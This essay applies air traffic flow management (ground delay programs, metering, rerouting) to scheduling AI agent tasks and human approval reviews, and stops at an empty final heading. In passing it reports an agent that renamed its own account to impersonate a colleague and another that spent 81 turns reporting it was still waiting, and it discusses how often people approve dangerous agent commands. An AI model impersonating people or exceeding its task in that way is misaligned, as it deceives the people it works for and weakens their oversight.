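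Fog at San Francisco can halve the airport's arrival rate, from 60 an hour to 30. The reduced rate is fairly predictable, but the time at which the fog will clear is not. Liu and Hansen, in *Ground Delay Program Decision-making using Multiple Criteria*, model a case like this with a steady flow of scheduled arrivals. If $D$ flights are due each hour, capacity is $C_L$ in fog and $C_H$ afterwards, and the plan assumes that the fog will clear after $T$ hours, the total planned ground delay works out to

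$$\frac{(D-C_L)(C_H-C_L)}{2(C_H-D)}\,T^2$$

With 45 flights due each hour, a plan for two hours of fog imposes a total of 60 hours of delay across all flights, while a plan for one hour imposes 15. The delay grows with the square of the planned duration, because a longer program holds more flights and holds them for longer. If managers plan for two hours and the fog clears after one, 45 of the 60 hours were unnecessary.

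Revising the plan when the fog clears can save only some of those hours. Flights that have already waited out their delay have lost that time, and flights still on the ground must reach the airport before they can use the extra capacity. If the shortest flight takes 45 minutes, no additional flights can land until 45 minutes after the fog lifts.

The losses are large in practice. In *Excess Delay from GDP*, Liu and Hansen (2024; Ke Liu, not the Yi Liu of the fog model) examined 1,210 programs at 33 American airports in 2019. They reconstructed each day without the program by moving the held flights' departures earlier, keeping the recorded taxi and flying times, and queueing the aircraft for the runway. Held flights arrived an average of 35.4 minutes later under the programs than in this reconstruction. The excess depended on variation in the time flights took to leave the gate and taxi,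 the choice and revision of the arrival rate, and the length of the program, among other factors. Real programs therefore fall well short of exchanging airborne delay for an equal amount of ground delay, though this does not mean they were a mistake, because aircraft would have spent more time circling without them.

Managers can reduce the loss by updating their holds as they learn more. Richetta and Odoni (1994), in *Dynamic solution to the ground-holding problem in air traffic control*, report that revised holds did better than fixed holds, plans based on a single forecast, or no holding. Managers can also hold the flights that can respond soonest. *Ground Delay Program Planning Under Uncertainty Based on the Ration-by-Distance Principle* gives long flights priority and puts more of the delay on short ones, which minimises total expected delay under certain assumptions about how managers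 run the program. Its extreme form is unfair to short flights, so the paper proposes a version with limits. A launch queue could start long tasks first for the same reason, but people who mostly request short tasks would then do most of the waiting.

An agent's finished pull request can go out of date while it waits for review, which is a different problem from the fuel an aircraft burns while it waits to land. The agent works from a copy of the shared code, and other people keep changing the original during the wait. If somebody edits the same lines, the two changes conflict and a person or an agent has to reconcile them. A subtler fault occurs when two changes combine without a conflict but don't work together, for example when one renames a function and the other still uses the old name. Either problem can lead to rework and another review.

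A finished pull request can wait long enough for the code around it to change. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, some pull requests with a substantive human review took three days or more to merge. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping software packages up to date, automatically updates its open pull requests when they conflict with newer code, and by default stops doing so after 30 days. These examples show that finished work needs upkeep, but not how often a wait of a few hours makes an agent's change out of date. A team can measure this by recording how long each pull request waited and whether it then needed reconciling with newer code.

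When tasks rarely touch the same code, an hour's wait after a task may be hardly worse than an hour's wait before it. If it is 1.25 times as bad, then under the single-flight rule, holding a task would be better only when the chance of a free reviewer is below 20%. If the team holds too many tasks, reviewers run out of work, and the team can't recover that review time later. The loss is smaller if reviewers have other useful work to do.

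### Ten tasks and one reviewer

Suppose a team with one reviewer requests ten tasks at 09:00. Each task takes an agent 30 minutes to run and the reviewer 20 minutes to review. If all ten launch immediately, they finish at 09:30. The reviewer starts the first review then and the last at 12:30, so the tasks wait an average of 90 minutes for review and a maximum of three hours. The last review ends at 12:50.

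If the tasks instead launch 20 minutes apart, the last launches at 12:00 and finishes at 12:30. Each task finishes just as the reviewer becomes free, so none waits for review. The last review still ends at 12:50. Holding the tasks moves the waiting from after the run to before it, but doesn't increase the number of reviews in the morning.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the example gives the reviewer no breaks or spare time. A team planning for 70% utilisation would launch tasks about 29 minutes apart.

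The main benefit of holding tasks is that people can still change them. By 09:45, the reviewer is partway through the first pull request and may have noticed that the agent uses an obsolete library. Only three tasks have launched by then, so the team can correct the instructions for the other seven. If all ten had launched at 09:00, they could all have the same fault. The team might also decide to drop some of the held tasks or combine two of them. Holding matters less for the order of review, because a reviewer can take finished pull requests in any order.

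Later launches also start from newer code. Suppose that whenever the team merges one of the ten changes, it has a 2% chance of conflicting with any given change that started from an older copy. The 2% is invented for the example. If all ten start at 09:00 and the reviewer approves each in turn, nine other changes merge before the tenth, whose chance of a conflict is

$$1-0.98^9 \approx 17\%$$

With launches 20 minutes apart, no more than two other changes merge between a task's launch and the end of its review, so its chance of a conflict is at most about 4%. Of the ten tasks, the expected number with a conflict falls from about 0.85 to 0.34. Tasks in separate codebases would not get this benefit.

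If the tenth task is held, the person who requested it gets no draft until 12:30. With an immediate launch, they could look at an unreviewed draft at 09:30 and perhaps learn something from it. If people often want agents' work only to explore ideas and don't intend to merge it, the team should probably let those tasks run without reserving a review slot.

### Uneven run times and a small buffer

The result above depends on every task taking exactly 30 minutes. Suppose the ten tasks instead take 20, 45, 30, 15, 50, 25, 30, 40, 15 and 30 minutes, in that order, so the average is still 30. With launches 20 minutes apart, the first task finishes at 09:20 and its review ends at 09:40, but the second task doesn't finish until 10:05. The reviewer has nothing to review for 25 minutes, and the last review ends at 13:05.

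The table shows what happens if the team launches more than one task at the start. The reviewer takes tasks in the order they finish, and idle time counts from the start of the first review.

| Launch pattern | Reviewer idle | Last review ends | Average wait for review | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 minutes | 25 min | 13:05 | 12.5 min | 30 min |
| Two at 09:00, then one every 20 minutes | 5 min | 12:45 | 12.5 min | 30 min |
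| Three at 09:00, then one every 20 minutes | None | 12:40 | 24 min | 40 min |
| All ten at 09:00 | None | 12:35 | 75 min | 145 min |

Launching one extra task at 09:00 removes most of the idle time without increasing the average wait. With two extra tasks, the reviewer is never idle, and the average wait is still less than a third of what it is when everything launches at once. The figures depend on the run times, but a small buffer of finished work would still give the reviewer something to do when the next task is late.

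Air traffic managers sometimes create a similar buffer on purpose. Ball and colleagues describe a "managed arrival reservoir", a short queue of aircraft in the air that managers build by planning a higher arrival rate for the first hour or two of a program. The reservoir fills gaps left by late or cancelled flights. AVweb's article calls airborne holds of five to 15 minutes ideal because they keep a steady supply of aircraft approaching the runway.

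Ball and colleagues also calculated the planned rates that would minimise airborne delay while limiting the number of unused landing slots. The best plans alternated between higher and lower rates, which produced several small reservoirs over the course of a program instead of one large one at the start. For a launch queue, this would mean occasionally adding an extra task when the supply of finished work runs low. The calculation included cancellations and unexpected arrivals but left out flights that arrive early or late, because they were too hard to include.

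In a separate simulation, an airport could handle 30 arrivals an hour, and each flight had a 15% chance of not turning up. Planning for more than 30 arrivals an hour reduced total delay but increased waiting in the air. Once the runway was almost fully in use, raising the planned rate further only turned ground delay into airborne delay. The same reasoning applies to agents, which sometimes fail to produce anything worth reviewing. If 15% of tasks end that way, a team with three review slots an hour would have to launch about 3.5 tasks an hour to fill them.

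Flights missing their assigned arrival times affected the airborne queue more than any other kind of uncertainty that Ball and colleagues simulated. They assumed that a flight could arrive up to five minutes early or 15 minutes late. Agents' run times probably vary much more, particularly on unfamiliar tasks, so a launch queue may need a bigger buffer relative to its hourly capacity than an airport does.

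### Timed launches and caps on open tasks

A team can avoid forecasting run times by limiting the number of open tasks. An agent then starts a new task only when a reviewer finishes with an earlier one. Manufacturers use the same rule, which they call constant work in process, to keep unfinished goods from piling up between machines.

Dependabot and Renovate, two common tools for updating software packages, already have limits like this. By default, Dependabot stops opening routine update pull requests when five are open, until someone merges or closes one. It has a separate limit of ten for security updates. Renovate's defaults are ten open pull requests at a time and two new ones an hour, so it combines a cap with a simple form of timed launch. Teams can change all of these limits except Dependabot's limit on security updates. None of the limits is based on how much time reviewers have.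 They also apply to each repository separately, so someone who looks after eight repositories could face 40 routine Dependabot pull requests without any repository exceeding the default limit.

A result from queueing theory called Little's law helps in choosing the cap. Over a long period,

$$\text{average number of open tasks} = \text{tasks completed per hour} \times \text{average hours each stays open}$$

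A reviewer who takes 20 minutes per review completes three tasks an hour. If the team always has four tasks open, whether running, waiting for review or under review, each stays open for an average of 80 minutes. With 12 open, the average rises to four hours, and the reviewer still completes three an hour. Once the reviewer is fully busy, raising the cap on open tasks only lengthens the wait.

A cap can also be too low. Each task in the example takes at least 50 minutes, 30 to run and 20 to review. Completing three tasks an hour therefore requires an average of 2.5 open tasks, so the cap has to be at least three. With a cap of two and run times of exactly 30 minutes, the reviewer would repeatedly run out of work and finish at 13:30 instead of 12:50. Uneven run times call for a slightly higher cap. On the ten uneven tasks, a cap of three ends the last review at 12:45, with an average wait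 of 11.5 minutes. A cap of four ends it at 12:35, as early as launching everything at once, with an average wait of 24 minutes instead of 75.

The cap should count running tasks as well as open pull requests. Counting only open pull requests works for Dependabot because it takes little time to prepare one. If a team applied the same rule to agents, all ten tasks could start at 09:00, when no pull requests were open yet, and the reviewer would have ten pull requests waiting at 09:30.

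Caps work well when reviews take longer than expected. Suppose each review takes 25 minutes, but tasks still run for 30 minutes and launch every 20. Each task then waits five minutes longer than the one before, so the tenth waits 45 minutes, and the queue keeps growing if more tasks follow. Under a cap of three, launches slow to the reviewer's pace, and the wait settles at 20 minutes. A cap also stops new launches automatically if the reviewer has to leave, while a timed schedule keeps launching tasks until somebody revises it.

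On the other hand, a cap counts three changes that each need an hour of review the same as three that each need five minutes. It also can't account in advance for a reviewer's afternoon off or provide a start time for each task. Abandoned work counts toward the cap too. If nobody deals with five old Dependabot pull requests, they fill the default limit and routine updates stop. A team using a cap therefore needs a rule for closing work that nobody intends to review.

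A team can use the two methods together. The queue can give each task a provisional launch time, so people know what to expect and can plan around absences, while the cap prevents a launch if too many tasks are still open. For the single reviewer in the example, a team could start with a cap of four, raise it if the reviewer often runs out of work, and lower it if finished changes regularly wait long enough to need reconciling.

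## Pacing approval requests from running agents

A launch queue can't delay an agent that is already running, and that agent may stop several times to ask for permission. If six agents ask within the same minute, five have to wait, and the reviewer has a reason to hurry. Aircraft in flight bunch together in the same way, and controllers use metering to spread them out.

### How metering spaces aircraft

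Metering software continuously predicts when each aircraft will reach a fixed point, such as the place where arrivals enter the airspace around an airport, and uses these predictions to assign crossing times. According to *Traffic Management Advisor (TMA)*, the software shows controllers the difference between an aircraft's scheduled and predicted times, and they then slow the aircraft or lengthen its path.

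Suppose controllers need two minutes between aircraft, and four aircraft are due at 14:00, 14:01, 14:02 and 14:10. The software would schedule them for 14:00, 14:02, 14:04 and 14:10, delaying the second by one minute and the third by two. The fourth keeps its time because it is already due more than two minutes after the third.

The older method, miles-in-trail, requires a fixed distance between consecutive aircraft in a stream. At eight miles a minute, a 16-mile gap keeps them two minutes apart. But if two streams merge, an aircraft from each can reach the merging point at the same time, even when both streams keep the required gaps. Doubling the gap to 32 miles makes room for both streams, but half the capacity goes unused whenever one of them is empty. Metering schedules both streams as a single sequence, and the FAA requires its staff to use it instead of miles-in-trail where feasible.

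Aircraft can absorb a delay more easily over a longer distance. To arrive six minutes later, an aircraft must slow down by about a third if it has 100 miles left to fly, but by only about a tenth if it has 400. Metering systems therefore add more timed points upstream. Newark is close to the edge of its control centre's airspace, which left controllers too little room to adjust arrivals. According to the FAA, four neighbouring centres began metering Newark's arrivals together in 2008, and at busy times they started adjusting aircraft that were still nearly 400 miles away.

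*Section 1. General* of the FAA's rules for controllers normally requires them to get each aircraft to its scheduled point within a minute of the scheduled time. If the predictions for an aircraft keep jumping, controllers can go back to a fixed gap between aircraft until the predictions settle. Keeping aircraft safely apart always takes priority over meeting the schedule.

### Giving each request a decision time

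A scheduling program that paces approval requests would have to estimate when each agent will make its next request. It could use records of similar tasks or the agent's list of remaining steps. Suppose a reviewer takes one minute per decision and the program allows one decision every 90 seconds. If three agents will probably request approval at 10:05, 10:05 and 10:06, the program gives them decision times of 10:05, 10:06:30 and 10:08.

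The second and third agents now have some time before their decisions. If the second still has tests that need no permission, it can run them first and ask slightly later. If the third has nothing else to do, it waits, ideally with its state saved. An early forecast helps for the same reason it helps at Newark, because an agent with several steps left before its request has more chances to reorder them. If a decision takes five minutes instead of one, the reviewer should take the five minutes and the program should move the later decision times back.

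These delays are acceptable for many agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents that organisations already use or are piloting. Of the 53 systems with response-time data, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Of the 20 systems examined in detailed case studies, 15 could work in the background and only five had to respond in real time. Metering is poorly suited to agents that must respond in real time, such as a voice agent talking to a customer.

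Forecasting is a bigger difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of stretches exceeded 45 minutes. With such a wide spread, an average would predict few individual requests to within a minute. Forecasts might be more accurate for a narrow kind of task, but nobody appears to have tested this. A team without reliable forecasts can enforce a minimum gap between requests, as air traffic controllers do between aircraft when predictions fluctuate.

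### How many agents one reviewer can serve

Pacing only works if the reviewer has enough time for all the requests. Researchers who study people controlling several robots have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction effort as roughly the time a person needs to get it going again. The number of robots that one person can operate, which they call fan-out, is

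$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction effort}}{\text{interaction effort}}$$

If an agent works for ten minutes between requests and each decision takes one minute, the agent needs one minute of the reviewer's attention in every 11. Eleven agents would fill all of the reviewer's time. At 70% utilisation, the reviewer could handle 7.7 agents, so seven is a sensible limit and would keep the reviewer busy about 64% of the time.

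Both inputs change the ceiling a lot. If the reviewer also needs half a minute to recall what the agent was doing, the interaction takes 1.5 minutes and the ceiling falls from 11 agents to 7.7, even if the reviewer has no free time. If each agent asks for approval every 45 seconds, one reviewer can't keep even two agents fully occupied. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort rises as a person takes on more robots, because there is more to remember about each one.

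Later research suggests treating 11 as an upper bound. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one person supervising several drones. Their predictions of how many drones the person could manage fell by up to 67% when they included the time drones spent waiting for attention. The main cause was the operator's delay in noticing that a drone needed attention. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, this delay reduced capacity by 36%. A 36% cut would reduce 11 agents to seven, and a 67% cut would reduce them to three or four. These percentages come from simulated drones and may differ for agents. An on-screen prompt should make an agent's request easier to notice, although it won't tell the reviewer everything that led up to it.

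*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) also found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can handle. Its model separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. As these times diverge, the number of robots the person actually handles falls further below the ceiling. A reviewer who doesn't trust an agent will check on it between requests, and the simple formula leaves out the time those checks take.

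Olsen and Goodrich propose a way to measure actual fan-out. A team could give one reviewer more agents than anyone could handle, then count at regular intervals how many are doing useful work. The average count is the estimate. This should be safe with harmless tasks but would be a bad idea with live databases.

### Agents that stop and agents that carry on

A busy reviewer automatically slows down an agent that stops while it waits, because it can't make another request, but an agent that carries on with other work can keep adding to the queue. The table compares the two, again with one-minute decisions and ten minutes of work between requests. For agents that stop, both times are assumed to vary randomly around those averages, with the same distribution as in the earlier queueing formula. Agents that carry on make a request every ten minutes, even if the last one is still unanswered.

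| Agents | Reviewer's utilisation (agents stop) | Average wait for a decision to begin (agents stop) | Growth of the queue (agents carry on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 59% | 51 seconds | None over time |
| 11 | 84% | 2 min 9 s | 6 requests an hour |
| 15 | 96% | 4 min 34 s | 30 requests an hour |
| 20 | Over 99% | 9 min 2 s | 60 requests an hour |

If 20 agents stop whenever they need approval, about half are idle at any moment, but the queue can never contain more than 20 requests. If they keep working instead, the queue grows to about 480 requests by the end of an eight-hour day. Their work also gets riskier the longer they wait, because an agent may build several steps on an action that the reviewer later refuses. A simple precaution is to allow each agent only one unanswered request. The agent can then do unrelated work while it waits, but must stop if it needs permission for something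 else.

Some agents keep running while they wait for a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in which an agent sent a question to a colleague in a simulated company, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. A program that suspends the agent and wakes it when the decision arrives would avoid this.

### A token bucket for requests

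A token bucket is a common way to limit traffic on computer networks, and it needs no forecasts. The bucket gains tokens at a steady rate until it is full. Each request uses one token to reach the reviewer, and if the bucket is empty, the request waits for the next token. The rate at which tokens arrive sets the long-run average, while the size of the bucket, called the burst, sets how many requests can get through together. With a rate of $r$ tokens an hour and a burst of $B$, the number of requests that reach the reviewer in any $t$ hours is at most

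$$B + rt$$

For a reviewer who takes one minute per decision, a team might set a rate of 40 requests an hour, or one token every 90 seconds, and allow bursts of up to five. At most 45 requests can then get through in any hour, which would take up 75% of the reviewer's time. Over the long run, the limit is 67%.

Suppose the bucket is full and 12 agents request approval at 10:00. Five requests reach the reviewer immediately, the sixth arrives at 10:01:30, and the twelfth arrives at 10:10:30. The reviewer never has more than five requests waiting or under review, but works without a break and finishes at 10:12, just as without the bucket. With a burst of one, the reviewer gets 30 seconds between reviews and finishes at 10:17:30. A larger burst therefore shortens the agents' waits but makes the reviewer work longer without a break.

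The bucket's main weakness is that it delays requests only after agents have made them, whereas metering can warn an agent ten minutes ahead that its decision will be delayed. An agent that asks constantly can also use up tokens that other agents need. Giving each agent its own small bucket, in addition to the reviewer's, would prevent that.

### Which request to answer first

When several requests are waiting, the order of decisions changes how long agents stand idle, but not the reviewer's total work. Suppose one request needs five minutes, another needs one minute, and each holds up a single agent. If the reviewer takes the long one first, the two agents wait a total of 11 minutes. If the short one goes first, the total is seven. But if six agents all depend on the long request, taking it first gives a total of 36 minutes, compared with 37 if the short one goes first. To minimise the total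 wait, the reviewer should rank requests by the number of agents held up divided by the minutes needed to decide, highest first.

Waiting can do more harm than leaving agents idle, so an agent that has stopped halfway through moving customer records should go ahead of six that are waiting to install packages. If the team ranks requests by urgency, a slow, unimportant one could wait all day, so the team needs a maximum wait after which any request moves to the front. It should base urgency on something people can check, or everyone will mark their own agents' requests as urgent.

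If there isn't time to answer everything properly, it can be better to leave some requests unanswered. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) gives an example in which an operator has 30 seconds for ten tasks. The value of spending $t$ seconds on a task is

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{5-t}}$$

The value of a task is close to zero for a hurried glance, reaches one half at five seconds, and levels off near one. Spending three seconds on each of the ten tasks gives a total value of about 1.2. The best policy is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, for a total of about 3.7. The example has no penalty for dropping a task. For approvals, dropping a request would have to mean denying permission, since letting the action run unchecked could do far more harm than a delay.

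### A release rule based on recent workload

A token bucket counts requests, but a reviewer who has just spent half an hour on difficult ones may need a longer pause than the count suggests. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, model an operator whose speed depends on recent workload. The operator's state $x$ is a number between zero and one that follows

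$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{b-x}{\tau}$$

where $b$ is one while the operator is working and zero otherwise, and $\tau$ sets how quickly past work stops mattering. In effect, $x$ is utilisation averaged over the recent past, with the latest minutes counting most. The time needed for a task depends on $x$ at the moment the task begins. It may be longest when the operator is either very idle or very busy, and Savla and Frazzoli cite an earlier experiment of theirs that found this U shape.

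Their rule releases the next task only when the operator is free and $x$ is at or below a threshold. They prove that, with the right threshold, the rule keeps the queue from growing without limit at the highest arrival rate that any release rule could sustain. Above that rate, the queue grows under any rule, and the team has to reduce demand or add reviewers.

Holding back requests can increase a reviewer's output if overload slows their decisions enough. When each decision is short compared with $\tau$, the number of decisions per minute is roughly the utilisation $x$ divided by the decision time in minutes. Suppose a decision takes one minute at up to 70% utilisation, then rises steadily to two minutes at 100%. The reviewer makes 42 decisions an hour at 70%, but only 30 at 100%. If a decision took only 1.2 minutes at 100%, the reviewer would make 50 an hour by working continuously, and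 pauses would reduce output. In this example, the threshold raises output only if a decision takes at least 43% longer at 100% utilisation than at 70%.

With $\tau$ set at 30 minutes, a fully rested reviewer could work for about 36 minutes before reaching a threshold of 0.7. After that, each one-minute decision would require a pause of about 25 seconds. The rule behaves much like a token bucket with a large burst, except that it counts minutes of work instead of requests, so a five-minute decision requires a longer pause.

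Savla and Frazzoli assume that identical tasks arrive at regular intervals and that none can be dropped. Their model also measures speed but not accuracy, which is a more serious problem for approvals. An overloaded reviewer may get faster by approving without reading, so the decision times have to come from approvals that meet a written standard, as do the review times used to set capacity.

### How people handle permission prompts now

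Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

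Anthropic published these results in August 2026 to support a product change, when it began replacing most approval prompts with an automated check by default on several of its plans. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. This comparison leaves out harmless commands blocked by mistake. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they may have cared less about damage than they would in their own code. Even so, a refusal rate of 5% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

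Metering spaces prompts out but doesn't reduce their number, so whether it helps depends on what causes the drop over a session. Spacing should help if people stop reading because prompts come too fast, but if they stop because they have already approved 50 harmless commands, delaying the next prompt by 90 seconds may not make them read it more carefully. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and nobody appears to have tested the same number of prompts at different speeds.

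Some people also avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In the earlier study, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A metering system that delays every prompt could lead more people to switch the prompts off.

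Many other agents stop for people often. Pan and colleagues collected answers on this for 60 deployed systems in 2025. Of these, 68% ran for no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Agents have become more capable since. Approval is only one of the reasons for stopping. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. A team that meters only permission prompts would therefore miss much of what takes up its reviewers' attention.

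### Asking less often

Batching related requests reduces the number of interruptions. Suppose a reviewer needs 40 seconds to recall the task and 20 seconds to judge each action. Five related requests take five minutes separately but two minutes and 20 seconds together, because the reviewer recalls the task only once. If they arrive two minutes apart, however, the first waits eight minutes for the fifth. A single careless click can also approve all five, so the reviewer should be able to refuse one without refusing the rest.

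An agent that stops to wait for approval of its first request can't add more requests to the batch. Batching therefore works best across several agents on the same project, or when one agent lists in advance the actions it will need. With a full list, the reviewer can approve the plan once instead of each step. If a plan takes five minutes to approve and the agent then works for two hours, the fan-out formula gives a ceiling of 25 agents.

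People seem to review plans more carefully than permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of that difference must come from people rejecting plans because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger.

A plan also can't reveal mistakes the agent has yet to make. Wang and colleagues used a language model to read the records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and trace each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. Half of these faults had occurred by 18% of the way through the run. Thirty-seven arose while the agents were setting up the task or deciding what to do, and 34 arose while they were carrying out actions. Approval at the start could have exposed at most some of the 37, because some of those decisions were made partway through the run. A second short review about a fifth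 of the way through would come after roughly half of the faults had occurred, with most of the run still ahead.

The agent that spent 81 turns waiting shows what plan approval can miss. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. A reviewer would probably have approved that plan. But the agent then renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. Plan approval should therefore cover only the actions listed in the plan, and the agent should have to submit a new request before doing anything else.

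## Routing reviews among people and automated checks

Rerouting sends work to a different reviewer, unlike holding and metering, which change when the work arrives. It helps when one person has a long queue and somebody else, or a program, could do the same review sooner. But the substitute may miss more faults, so a team has to weigh the harm from those misses against the harm from waiting.

### How airlines list acceptable routes

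An airline knows how much extra fuel a detour would burn and which connections would be missed, while traffic managers know where the congestion is. When bad weather forces a reroute, they negotiate by voice, one flight at a time, with no shared view of the available routes, according to NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability*.

Airlines can also state their preferences in advance. The FAA's *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014) describes a scheme in which traffic managers set a capacity for each congested area, and airlines list the routes they would accept for a flight, with a relative cost for each. Software then assigns the flight either a route around the congestion or a route through it with a controlled departure time. An airline can instead file an ordinary flight plan, but then it can't indicate whether it prefers a detour or a delay.

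The FAA's example is a flight from Denver to Washington Dulles with seven options. The preferred route has a relative cost of 0, and the others have costs of 25, 35, 50, 65, 90 and 120. The airline accepts some options only between certain times, and needs 45 minutes' notice for the two with the highest costs. A patent, *Relative trajectory cost*, describes these costs as the minutes the airline is willing to hold the flight on the ground.

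Suppose a flight faces a ground delay of 40 minutes on its preferred route, 20 minutes on the second and none on the third. Adding each route's relative cost to its delay gives 40, 45 and 35, so the third route is best. *Quality of Candidate Flights and Submission Prediction in Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute* describes a NASA tool with a similar test, in which a flight becomes a candidate for rerouting when another route would save more delay than that route's relative cost.

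Estes and Ball (2019) found in *Alternative resource allocation mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* that the scheme can discourage airlines from disclosing their options accurately. It can also cause too much delay even when managers choose its settings correctly.

### Listing the options for a review

The counterpart for agents is a list attached to each review, showing who could do it, how well and how soon. Suppose an agent's change to some billing code contains one serious fault. The team counts missing the fault as a loss of 10, in whatever unit it uses, and each hour of waiting as a loss of 0.2.

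| Option | Wait | Chance of missing the fault | Cost of misses plus waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing expert | 4 hours | 5% | 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30 |
| Generalist | 20 minutes | 15% | 1.50 + 0.07 = 1.57 |
| Automated check alone | None | 30% | 3.00 |

The change should wait for the expert. If the penalty for a miss were only 1, the totals would be 0.85, 0.22 and 0.30, and the generalist should take it. The choice also depends on how often changes contain faults. If only one in ten billing changes has a serious fault, the expected penalty for misses falls to a tenth but the penalty for waiting stays the same, so the generalist is again the better choice. Without a rough estimate of its fault rate, a team can't tell which reviewer to choose.

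Reviewers may have the same reason as airlines to hide options. Someone who admits to knowing the billing code could end up with every billing change. A team can reduce that incentive by building the reviewer lists from records of who has worked on the code, and by counting reviews toward each person's workload.

### Dividing ten reviews between two people

Choosing the best option for each review separately breaks down when everyone wants the same expert. The team then has to choose all the assignments together. If $c_i$ is the cost of missing the fault in item $i$, $m_{ij}$ is the chance that reviewer $j$ misses it, and $x_{ij}$ is one if reviewer $j$ gets the item and zero otherwise, the team wants to minimise

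$$\sum_i \sum_j c_i\, m_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

while giving each item to exactly one reviewer and giving reviewer $j$ no more than $C_j$ items. Operations researchers call this an assignment problem.

Suppose ten changes need review, each with one fault. A missed fault does 10 units of harm in five of the changes and 1 unit in the other five. An expert misses 5% of faults, a generalist misses 15%, and each can review six changes.

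| Assignment | Expected cost from the expert | Expected cost from the generalist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert takes all five high-stakes items and one other | 2.55 | 0.60 | 3.15 |
| Each takes half of both kinds, on average | 1.375 | 4.125 | 5.50 |
| Generalist takes all five high-stakes items and one other | 0.20 | 7.65 | 7.85 |

Giving each person five items at random would produce the even split on average. Assigning the higher-stakes items to the more skilled reviewers cuts the expected cost by 43% without adding review time.

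The same calculation shows the value of the expert's time. If the expert could take only four items, one high-stakes item would go to the generalist and the total would be 4.25. A fifth place on the expert's list would lower the total by 1.0. A sixth would lower it by only another 0.1, because the expert would already have all the high-stakes items. A team could use these figures to decide whether to ask the expert for another half hour.

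In this example, ranking by stakes gives the right answer because the expert's advantage is the same on every item. Ranking can fail when people know different parts of the code. Suppose Ana misses 5% of faults in payment code and 10% in database code, while Ben misses 30% and 12%, and each has time for one review. If the database change arrives first and goes to Ana because she is better at both, Ben gets the payment change, and their miss rates add up to 40 points. Swapping the assignments lowers the total to 17. A program that assigns each review the moment it arrives can't compare these options, so it is worth collecting an hour's reviews and assigning them together, provided none is urgent.

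If reviews differ in length, each person's limit should be set in minutes instead of items, which requires a forecast of how long each review will take.

### DeCCaF and a team of simulated fraud analysts

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that solves this kind of problem for fraud alerts. A classifier estimates whether an application for a bank account is fraudulent, and a second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of applications to analysts or to the classifier to maximize the expected number of correct decisions within each person's capacity. The training gives more weight to expensive mistakes.

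The second model learns from ordinary work records in which only one analyst judged each case. Many earlier methods need every analyst's opinion on every training case, which few organisations have. The model also takes capacity as an input when it assigns cases, so it doesn't need retraining when an analyst takes a day off.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of artificial applications modelled on real ones, with teams of nine simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application. In the main setup, the nine analysts and the classifier each received a tenth of the alerts. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, assuming that wrongly rejecting an honest applicant costs about 6% as much as accepting a fraudulent one. Its two columns differ in how many honest applicants the first screening flags by mistake.

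| Method | 5% of honest applicants flagged | 15% of honest applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best available analyst, one case at a time | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

In the second column, choosing the best available analyst case by case did no better than random assignment. This fits the example of Ana and Ben, but it doesn't prove that batching made the difference, because the case-by-case method also used a separate model for each analyst while DeCCaF used one for the whole team.

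DeCCaF, which routes reviews by analysts' predicted skill, cut the cost by 1% to 19% compared with random assignment across six combinations of screening and error costs. The 1% came from a case in which the model was worse than chance at predicting when analysts would be right, and the comparison in that case was inconclusive.

A software team would find that hard to learn. DeCCaF trained on about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, and its results got worse with fewer. A reviewer who does six reviews a day would need almost two years to produce that many. The training also requires the right answer for every case, but nobody knows about most of the faults that reviewers miss. Most teams can probably support only rough categories, such as who has worked on which part of the code.

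### FALCON and a reviewer who tires

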